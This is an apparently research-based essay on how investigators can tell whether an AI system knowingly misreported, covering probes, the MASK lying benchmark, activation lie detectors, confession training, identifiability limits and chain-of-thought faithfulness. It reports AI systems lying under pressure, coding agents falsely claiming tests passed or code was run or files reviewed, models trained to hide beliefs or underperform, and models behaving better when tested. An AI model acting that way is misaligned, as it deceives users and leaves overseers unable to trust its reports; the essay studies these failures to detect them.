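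Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models on about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. They trained the probe on other questions, so it can't simply have memorised these answers.

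In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) look for stored facts without access to activations, so they can test commercial models. They give a model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a fact and check whether it can supply the missing name or date. Then they ask about the same fact in other ways. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band first played there.

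By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The gap partly reflects the scoring, since a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it correctly answers all four differently worded questions. Still, before blaming missing knowledge, an investigator can easily test for a recall failure by asking again and letting the model reason first.

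### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers train a probe with the correct answers, so the probe may extract information that the model cannot use. This objection applies to all the probe results above and to those from the letter-counting experiment.

A probe's success may depend on help that the model doesn't get. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models struggle to match shapes that have no name, although their activations contain enough information to do so. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) repeated the matching task with two kinds of readout. For Qwen3-VL-2B, readouts that compared the activations at the marked shapes were right 93 to 100% of the time, but the matching shapes were identical down to the pixel, so this mostly measured the input. A probe limited to the position from which the model produces its answer scored 36%, only slightly above the model's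 31%.

The larger Qwen3-VL-8B did have a substantial gap, with 64% for the limited probe and 41% for the model. To find out whether the model used the signal that the probe was reading, Zhang edited the activations in four steps:

1. Find the part of the activations from which the probe reads its answer.
2. Remove that part, or make it two to four times stronger.
3. Let the model continue and see whether its answers change.
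4. Repeat with random edits of the same size, to check that any change is specific to the signal.

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than with random edits. The probe could read the right answer, but the model's output did not depend on it, at least at that layer. Such a result is not conclusive, because the model could carry a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Even an edit that improves the answers can be misleading. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object in a photograph was relative to another, then repeated each question with a blank grey image. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

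| Direction | Probe | Model with photograph | Model with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

In the middle row, the probe and the edit that strengthened the signal had both picked up the model's habit of answering "above". The probe is right 94% of the time and the model only 59%, which looks like unused evidence, and the edit raised the model's accuracy to 79%. But accuracy rose almost as much with the blank image, so the extra correct answers did not come from the photograph. In the bottom row, the model did worse with the photograph than without it, so it was using the visual evidence, but the wrong way round.

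Blank images are unusual inputs and might disrupt a model's answers, so Liao and colleagues also tried black images, noise, scrambled photographs and real photographs that did not match the question. They reached the same conclusions.

Even an accurate probe may not predict much about what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes almost perfectly detected errors that the researchers had inserted, but did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would then fail. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used 400 medical cases that doctors had sorted into hazardous and harmless. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's answers caught only 45.1% of the hazardous cases. These are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much evidence went unused. Editing the activations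 closed only part of the gap.

Edits can also stop working when the situation changes. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research on attention heads, the small units that carry out attention. Some heads seemed to push the model's answer towards the document and others towards its training, but they could swap roles when the conflict between document and training changed slightly. Switching off a "training" head may therefore make a model follow the lease in one conversation but not in another.

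Zhang's second task shows how this kind of analysis can lead to a repair. The models had to match corresponding points on different objects of the same kind in real photographs. The information was in the part of the model that represents the images but never reached the position where the model produces its answer. Zhang retrained only the heads that compare the two images, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy rose by 25 to 28 percentage points.

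## How can one tell that a system knew the truth and reported something else?

Suppose the coding agent has worked out that two of the 40 tests failed and still tells the developer that all of them passed. Anyone who calls this a knowing misreport is claiming three things:

1. The model represented the two failures when it wrote the report.
2. The report contradicts that representation.
3. The contradiction depends on an incentive or an instruction, so the model would report the failures if nothing favoured hiding them.

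The third condition rules out accidents. A model that writes "48 tests" after writing "40" in its reasoning has also contradicted itself, but this is a slip that a change of incentives would not prevent.

With a recording of the run, an investigator could restart the agent just before its closing message and ask it how many tests failed. The investigator could also restart it from the same point without whatever favours claiming success, such as an instruction to finish by a deadline, and let it write its report again.

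| Origin | Answer when asked how many tests failed | Report without the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error (it misread the log) | none | all passed |
| Ignored evidence | two | all passed |
| Indifference to the truth | varies between runs | varies between runs |
| Knowing misreport | two | two failed |

An indifferent model writes the success message because such messages usually end such tasks, without having settled whether it is true.

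Real cases don't always fit the table neatly, because a model that ignored the log may read it more carefully once someone asks about it or removes the deadline. Either change would make ignored evidence look like a knowing misreport. Evidence from before the false sentence, such as a chain of thought that mentions the two failures, is better.

A false account of the model's own reasoning is a separate problem. For example, a model might copy an answer from a leaked answer key and then present a derivation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that omit what drove an answer from reports that misstate what an agent did. An agent can check what it did because its tool calls are in its context window. It may have no comparable record of what caused its answer, so it could describe the cause wrongly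 without knowing it.

### Do models have beliefs?

To say that a model "knew" something presupposes that it has something like beliefs. Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they track the truth anyway, at least in some domains, because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because that improves its predictions. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and they propose four criteria for a belief-like representation:

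- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from it is mostly true on subjects the model should know.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks the negation as false, and rewording makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write, so its answers change when researchers alter it.

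Each criterion is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Probes from one earlier study identified true statements with high accuracy, but that study's data had no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. Even with negations included, the true statements in most test sets are also easy to verify online, so a probe may have learned to detect either "true" or "true and easy to verify online". Zhang's experiment was a test of use, and the representation failed it because editing the activations hardly changed the answers.

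Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because behaviour offered little evidence in 2024, when they could still write that models do no long-term planning. Agents now plan and act for hours, which makes behavioural definitions more practical. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They also expect a model to use what it believes, so one that believes Paris is the capital of France should give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Similarly, a coding agent that announces success and then goes back to fix the two failing functions is acting on the belief that they failed.

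In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model used feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a sentence into French, but replied that it had no information when the user asked directly about their gender. On new tasks like the translation, models built on two versions of Qwen acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases.

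A model trained to say false things is not necessarily lying, so researchers need to check what it believes. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex, with no sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

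Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a system knew. Researchers would normally remove an incentive to deceive by changing the context, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this can also change what the model believes or start it playing a part. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count it as a lie because the default assistant says otherwise. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that the statement is false in the context where it makes it, and a model absorbed in a role may not. Their definition suits an incident investigator better, since the question is what the system represented at the time. Von Klinski's has advantages for protecting users, who see the same falsehood either way.

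### MASK: the same question with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues turned their definition of belief into a test of lying, called MASK, that needs no access to activations. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Each test has three parts:

1. **Belief.** The model answers neutral questions about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check whether its answers fit together. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief.
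2. **Pressure.** A separate prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt, which include requests to invent statistics, to stand by an earlier falsehood and to continue a draft that contains one.
3. **Comparison.** A second language model converts each response into a value for the fact, and a program compares the values.

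If B is the belief, S the statement under pressure and T the truth, then

lie: S ≠ B; inaccuracy: B ≠ T.

A model that believes the rate was 3% and reports 3% under pressure is wrong but honest. If it instead reports the correct rate, 11.4%, MASK counts the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model believes.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no consistent belief in at least 27% of them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which is a good reason not to treat a factual accuracy score as a measure of honesty.

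Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o therefore labelled as false most of the statements that MASK counts as lies, but the agreement is too low to establish whether any particular statement was a lie.

Newer models do much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the test, because 1,000 of its examples are public. The improvement also hasn't been steady, since Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more likely to say things it knows are false when a system prompt tells it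 to.

### False reports of work

An agent can make a false report in ordinary work without being asked to lie. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce documented cases in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it had never run. Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in o3-mini, for example when they gave it a program and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly. They note that without a chain of thought, it can be unclear whether such a claim is a hallucination, an attempt to please or deliberate deception. They found that, for certain difficult requests, o3-mini's chain of thought often revealed an intention to deceive.

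Larger studies have measured how common false work reports are, but they mostly cannot show how often the agent knew its report was false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

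An admission that a report was false does not prove that the system knew this when it made the report. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The code failed to create them because it discarded every command that began with a comment, and all the commands did. The agent discovered this only when it re-examined the code after the user complained. It had overstated its evidence, but nothing suggests that it knew the fix had failed.

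Smyth and colleagues tested a claim that is harder to get wrong by accident, a model's account of what it had reviewed. They asked 12 models to review a set of files that fitted in the context window and to report what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened everything.

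No prompt told these agents to lie, and their own tool-call records contained the evidence against their claims. But an agent could lose track of which of many files it had opened, or believe a subagent's report. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues deliberately infer nothing about intent, so their figures combine knowing misreports with ignored evidence and indifference. A follow-up could stop each run before the final message and ask the agent which files it had not read.

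Studies of broken tools help separate these origins. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault, depending on the model. The rate rose to 38.3% when the tool returned plausible but incomplete data. One agent gave total revenue as $32,000 when the answer was $48,750, because it had received only half of the rows and added those up. If nothing marked the data as incomplete, this was an honest error.

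*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports that reading, since agents that were told of a failure reported it honestly. However, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found a substantial gap in reporting even though every task showed the model a failed tool call. When a model has been shown the failure, missing information can't explain a false report. The model must have misread the failure, ignored it or knowingly concealed it.

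Developers' 2026 system cards also mostly measure symptoms. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding. The honesty section of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card covers factual hallucinations, false premises, invented inputs and MASK. Of these, only MASK is designed to compare what a model says with what it believes.

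Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 4.6% of summaries were dishonest in Anthropic's test of summarising failed coding sessions, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement for anyone who relies on the summaries, whatever caused it.

### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

If training rewards a model for answers that look successful, admitting a fault can lower its reward. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method to avoid this. The model first gives its normal answer, which receives the usual reward for the task. It then writes a "confession", a separate report on its own conduct, which is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

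*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning that the trained model seldom misbehaved without confessing. It also objects that the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training for honest confessions could in theory make the answers worse. Its own method puts honest reporting in an add-on to the network that stays off while the model does its normal work.

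A confession can reveal only what the model represents, so an agent that misread the test log would honestly say it had nothing to confess. The confession also comes after the answer, and the model may notice the two failures only while confessing. In that case, admitting them does not show that the model knew about them when it wrote the original report.

Asking for the self-report at the same time as the answer would avoid the timing problem but may not make the report more honest. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that the model filled in alongside its ordinary report. The researcher requested the record in the prompt but did not train the model to be honest in it, and the record mirrored the report. Giving a model a place to list problems therefore does not replace training that rewards disclosing them.

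### Detectors that read activations

A lie detector for a language model is usually a probe trained to distinguish the activations of honest replies from those of dishonest ones. Researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Another measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest.

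Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled replies from 2025, tests whether detectors work on lies unlike those they were trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several types of lie, including one where the model denies knowing an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose, and another where it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Cooney and colleagues report that two leading kinds of detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors trained on one type of lie often fail on others, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

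Cooney and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests. When a prompt told models to lie, three detectors based on activations or output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the same detectors fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought did better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the chain of thought.

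Probes may fail because they have learned something that merely accompanies lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in the wrong format, as "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right one, as "[11]". In another, true and false answers both followed a prompt to play someone like a flat-earther, so the prompt could not give the label away. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

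| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the role-play prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict supplied facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

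A score near zero in the last column means that the probe almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, so it was largely tracking obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the bottom row and chose its training examples to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score in that column is unsurprising. Its result on role-play is more impressive. Other accidental cues probably remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for such cues but scored only 0.17 on role-play.

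Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report the best recent results in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, then tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Two models might deny a goal in the same words, one truthfully and one falsely, so nobody could identify the lie from the words alone. The probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths.

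This is real progress, but the test kept only lies that a monitor had also detected in the chain of thought, which may have left out the hardest cases. For these models, the activations also added little to what careful questioning could reveal. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about its honesty worked about as well as the main probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

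The training data also limits what a flag means. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if its context contains clear evidence for it, and most of their training examples rely on this rule. An agent that writes "all tests passed" when its log shows two failures therefore counts as knowingly saying something false, even if it misread the log. The rule is reasonable for short, simple transcripts but doubtful for long agent runs. Any detector trained this way depends on the test of belief that its makers used to label the examples.

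A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Suppose the same rates held for 10,000 work reports, of which 100 were knowingly false. At the 2% setting, the probe would flag about 57 of the false reports and 198 honest ones, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. The probe also used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts from Gemini. It can therefore show that a transcript looks like falsification, but not what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

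## Which origins cannot be told apart from behaviour alone?

Better detectors would solve some of these problems, but more data cannot separate two origins that would produce exactly the same behaviour. A developer who collects a million of the coding agent's reports instead of a thousand will know the rate of false ones more precisely, but still won't know whether misreading or misreporting is responsible if both would produce that rate.

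A cause is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, distinguish it from its rivals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this idea to tests of AI systems. A hypothesis about a system is verifiable under a given test only if no other hypothesis predicts the same probability for every possible result.

### Three unknowns and one score

Suppose a system must do three things to give a correct answer. It must perceive its input correctly, which it does with probability p. It must then use the evidence properly (u) and report its conclusion honestly (h). If an error at any stage always spoils the answer, then

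accuracy = p × u × h.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observed accuracy of 0.72 fits both of these systems:

| p (perception) | u (use of evidence) | h (honest report) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The first system never misreports, while the second perceives everything correctly but misreports one in five of its correct conclusions. The developer has one equation and three unknowns. The wrong answers might help, for example if misreports always made failures look like successes while misreadings erred in both directions, but that would also be an assumption about the system.

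To get more equations, the developer can intervene on one stage at a time. Replacing the input with a perfect description sets p to 1. If accuracy rises to 0.80, then u × h = 0.80 and p = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The developer then restores the original input and removes whatever favours a false report, which should set h to 1. If accuracy is now 0.81, then p × u = 0.81, so h = 0.72 / 0.81 ≈ 0.89 and u = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90.

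The second step assumes that the system becomes perfectly honest once the incentive is gone. But a habit of claiming success might persist, so that h rises only to 0.95. The same measurements then imply that u is about 0.95 and the original h about 0.84. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumed honesty without the incentive | u | h | Misread, per 100 answers | Evidence misused | Misreported |
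|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Honesty without the incentive can't be below 0.90 here, because u would then exceed 1. The two interventions therefore rule out a completely honest system, but the number of misreports could be anywhere from 9 to 18 per 100 answers.

The first step has the usual weakness of a substitution test, because the description may also make the reasoning easier. If it raised u by 5%, the true p would be about 0.945 instead of 0.90. The formula also assumes that no later stage can correct a misread input, whereas a better reasoner alone could fix many of the errors that Yang and colleagues traced to perception.

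### Seeing and answering

Psychologists know a version of this problem from experiments on perception. They use signal detection theory to analyse judgements such as whether a faint light was present. It separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a signal from noise, from any bias towards one answer. Let H be the share of signals that the observer reports, and F the share of blank trials on which the observer reports a signal anyway. If z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then sensitivity is

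d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the measure of bias depends on the sum, z(H) + z(F). Even this separation needs an assumption. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, simple versions of the theory treat the evidence as normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not a signal is present.

Signal detection theory also can't show whether a bias arises in perception or in the decision. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether lines were long or short. They included the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails that point outwards make a line look longer, and modelled it purely as an error of perception. The illusion changed the measure of bias but not the measure of sensitivity. Many researchers take that pattern as proof that an effect arises in the decision,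 which would be wrong here.

For example, one observer sees every line as 0.8 cm longer than it is, and answers "long" when a line looks longer than 6 cm. Another sees lengths correctly and answers "long" above 5.2 cm. Both call a line "long" when its actual length is over 5.2 cm, so their answers are always the same. Similarly, an agent that rarely mentions failing tests may see the failures as less serious than they are, or may judge them correctly but mention only more serious ones.

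Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, had to separate perceptual bias from decision bias in monkeys, which can't describe what they see. The monkeys judged which way a patch of dots was moving while a moving background distorted its apparent direction. The measured bias is the sum of the two biases, so the researchers mixed in trials with a neutral background and assumed the decision bias was the same on every trial. In one simulation, the decision bias was 10 degrees and one background added a perceptual bias of 20 degrees. The measured bias would be 10 degrees on neutral trials and 30 on distorted trials, and subtracting gives the correct 20.

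That assumption fails if the animal has a reason to answer differently on the two kinds of trial. Dong and colleagues also simulated a learner that received rewards for reporting the true direction. It learned to compensate for the illusion, and after about 20 sessions the measured bias had disappeared, although the learner's perception had not changed. Training an AI model on correct answers could hide a misperception in the same way, and the error might reappear on inputs where the learned correction doesn't apply.

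### Goals and competence

An agent that writes a false report may have the wrong goal, such as appearing successful, or may be pursuing the right goal badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which. They describe an agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

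For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as an agent that wants nothing, or one that wants to do exactly what it does at every moment. A sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity. For example, an agent that wants accurate reports and is good at writing them behaves exactly like one that wants false reports and is hopelessly bad at writing them.

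These results assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more tests can't help. Neither can edited replays, which only show what the agent would do in further situations. The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first proof, because it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable for measuring complexity.

The theorem means that investigators need some assumption about competence that behaviour can't supply, though some explanations can still be more believable than others. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. If an agent can count failing tests whenever someone asks, it is reasonable to assume that it didn't write "all tests passed" because it was bad at counting. An incident report that attributes a goal to an agent should state the assumption behind it. The theorem covers only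 behaviour, so it leaves open how much activations could add.

Tests are even less informative if a system can detect that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro proves that, under explicit assumptions, a finite set of behavioural tests can then only narrow the explanations to a group that predict the same behaviour under test. To show that such systems can exist, he trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, though it was less consistent when the prompt only implied one. The same results could come from a model that has overfitted to the look of tests or from one that strategically behaves well when tested. Tests are still useful for catching failures, and a pass is evidence about behaviour under similar conditions.

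### Representation and process

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that a theory can often make up for a different representation by changing the processes that work on it. Suppose f translates each picture into an equivalent set of statements, and T is a process that changes pictures. The rival theory can use the process

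T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,

which translates the statements back into a picture, applies T, and translates the result into statements again. The two theories then predict the same behaviour. They can even predict the same response times, if the translation is fast enough.

Anderson's example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter R and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. They might rotate a mental picture in small steps, or they might store a description of the letter's strokes that includes an angle and change that angle in small steps. Either process takes longer for a more tilted letter.

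The proof requires the second representation to preserve every distinction that the first one does. Likewise, an AI system whose internal picture has lost the two failing tests cannot reliably answer "two", whatever process it uses. If it does so without going back to the log, the information was still there. But a system that keeps the information and never uses it behaves exactly like one that lost it. So when evidence has no effect on behaviour, investigators can't tell misperception from ignored evidence until they find a task on which the system uses the information.

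Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions, and rejected the claim that behavioural data can't distinguish between alternative models. The two partly agree, because Anderson accepted that behaviour can count against a particular combination of representation and process. But he argued that such evidence can't rule out the representation if the theorist is free to change the process. He also allowed that simplicity, efficiency or physiological data might settle the question. For a neural network, the equivalent of physiological data is the activations, which developers can record in full, even if they struggle to interpret them.

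### What an edited replay adds

Researchers often explain an agent's failure by having a person or a language model read the finished transcript and choose a label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that such a label can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. If the coding agent's instructions mention a deadline and its report is false, the deadline may have caused the false report or may have been irrelevant. They want investigators to test the label with an edited replay that changes only what the agent sees of its history, and they describe four kinds of edit:

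- Repair an error in the history.
- Keep the words but change who appears to have written them.
- Replace part of the history with neutral or idealised text of the same length.
- Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

The second kind can separate two origins directly. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The models could evidently recognise many errors that they had let stand in their own reasoning, so inability doesn't explain those failures.

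Replaying a task from a fixed point is more informative about the effect of an edit to the agent's context than rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed, then samples the agent's next step several times with the original context and several times with the edited one. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnoses of agent failures, also compares each change with a placebo at the same step, which guards against mistaking the effect of any interruption for the effect of the edit.

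Suppose the coding agent falsely reports success in 18 of 20 continuations with the original history, 17 of 20 after an irrelevant edit of the same length, and 4 of 20 after the investigator removes the deadline. The deadline would then be responsible for most of the false reports, but it could have caused them by making the model skim the log, dismiss the failures or conceal them. Replaying an edited history can show which part of it mattered without showing which stage that part affected. To find the stage, the investigator could also ask the model how many tests failed, once with the deadline and once without it.

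Biased reasoning is harder to detect this way. The agent might decide that the two failing tests are "flaky" (failing at random) and so report success. If it really represents them as flaky, neither a question about them nor a perfect lie detector would reveal anything wrong. The investigator has to change which conclusion is convenient while keeping the evidence the same, for example by letting the agent finish just as easily with failures on record. If the agent then takes the failures seriously, convenience had been influencing how it interpreted them.

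An edited history can also conflict with the state of the files. If an agent's earlier mistake damaged the code, a history without the mistake describes code that no longer exists. To measure the mistake's full effect, investigators have to restore the files as well. In the benchmark *ChainSWE* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% of them when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, and 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier fixes.

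A restored run can diverge from the original if the snapshot leaves out something the run depends on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then compared the restored runs with the originals. The restored runs diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Copies restored from the same snapshot all agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position as well removed every divergence.

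No language model took part in that test, and the final outcomes were the same in every run, so the practical damage is unknown. An unedited replay is still an easy check. If it doesn't reproduce the original behaviour at about the original rate, investigators shouldn't attribute a later difference to their edit.

### Asking the system

Asking a system what it believed may not distinguish an honest error from a misreport, because a system that is keeping up a lie may also lie in its answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that investigators must then rely on what the system says in other contexts, where it may believe something different.

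Researchers gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. But under prompts from the MASK benchmark, Gemini nearly always dropped its character once they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, even though it contradicted what Gemini says about itself elsewhere.

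### How much do chains of thought leave out?

A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To measure this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, so about three in ten omitted something that had driven the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint. The least acknowledged type had a rate of 35.5%, hints that exploited a tendency to agree with the user had a rate of 53.9%, and the rest had higher rates.

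Young cites lower figures from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit hints when training rewarded them for results mentioned those hints in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, so small differences between papers mean little. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that a different method of classifying the same kind of text could raise the rate from 69.7% to as much as 82.6%. For hints that exploited agreement with the user, Young reports that two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06).

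Even a rough rate helps an investigator interpret silence. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint drove an answer, and that models never acknowledge a hint that had no effect. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it mattered anyway is

(1 − a) / (2 − a),

where a is the rate of acknowledgement. At Young's average rate, silence lowers the chance from 50% to about 23%. For the most faithful model it would fall to 9%, and for the least faithful only to 38%. A chain of thought that mentions a plan to deceive is therefore much stronger evidence than one that doesn't is reassuring.

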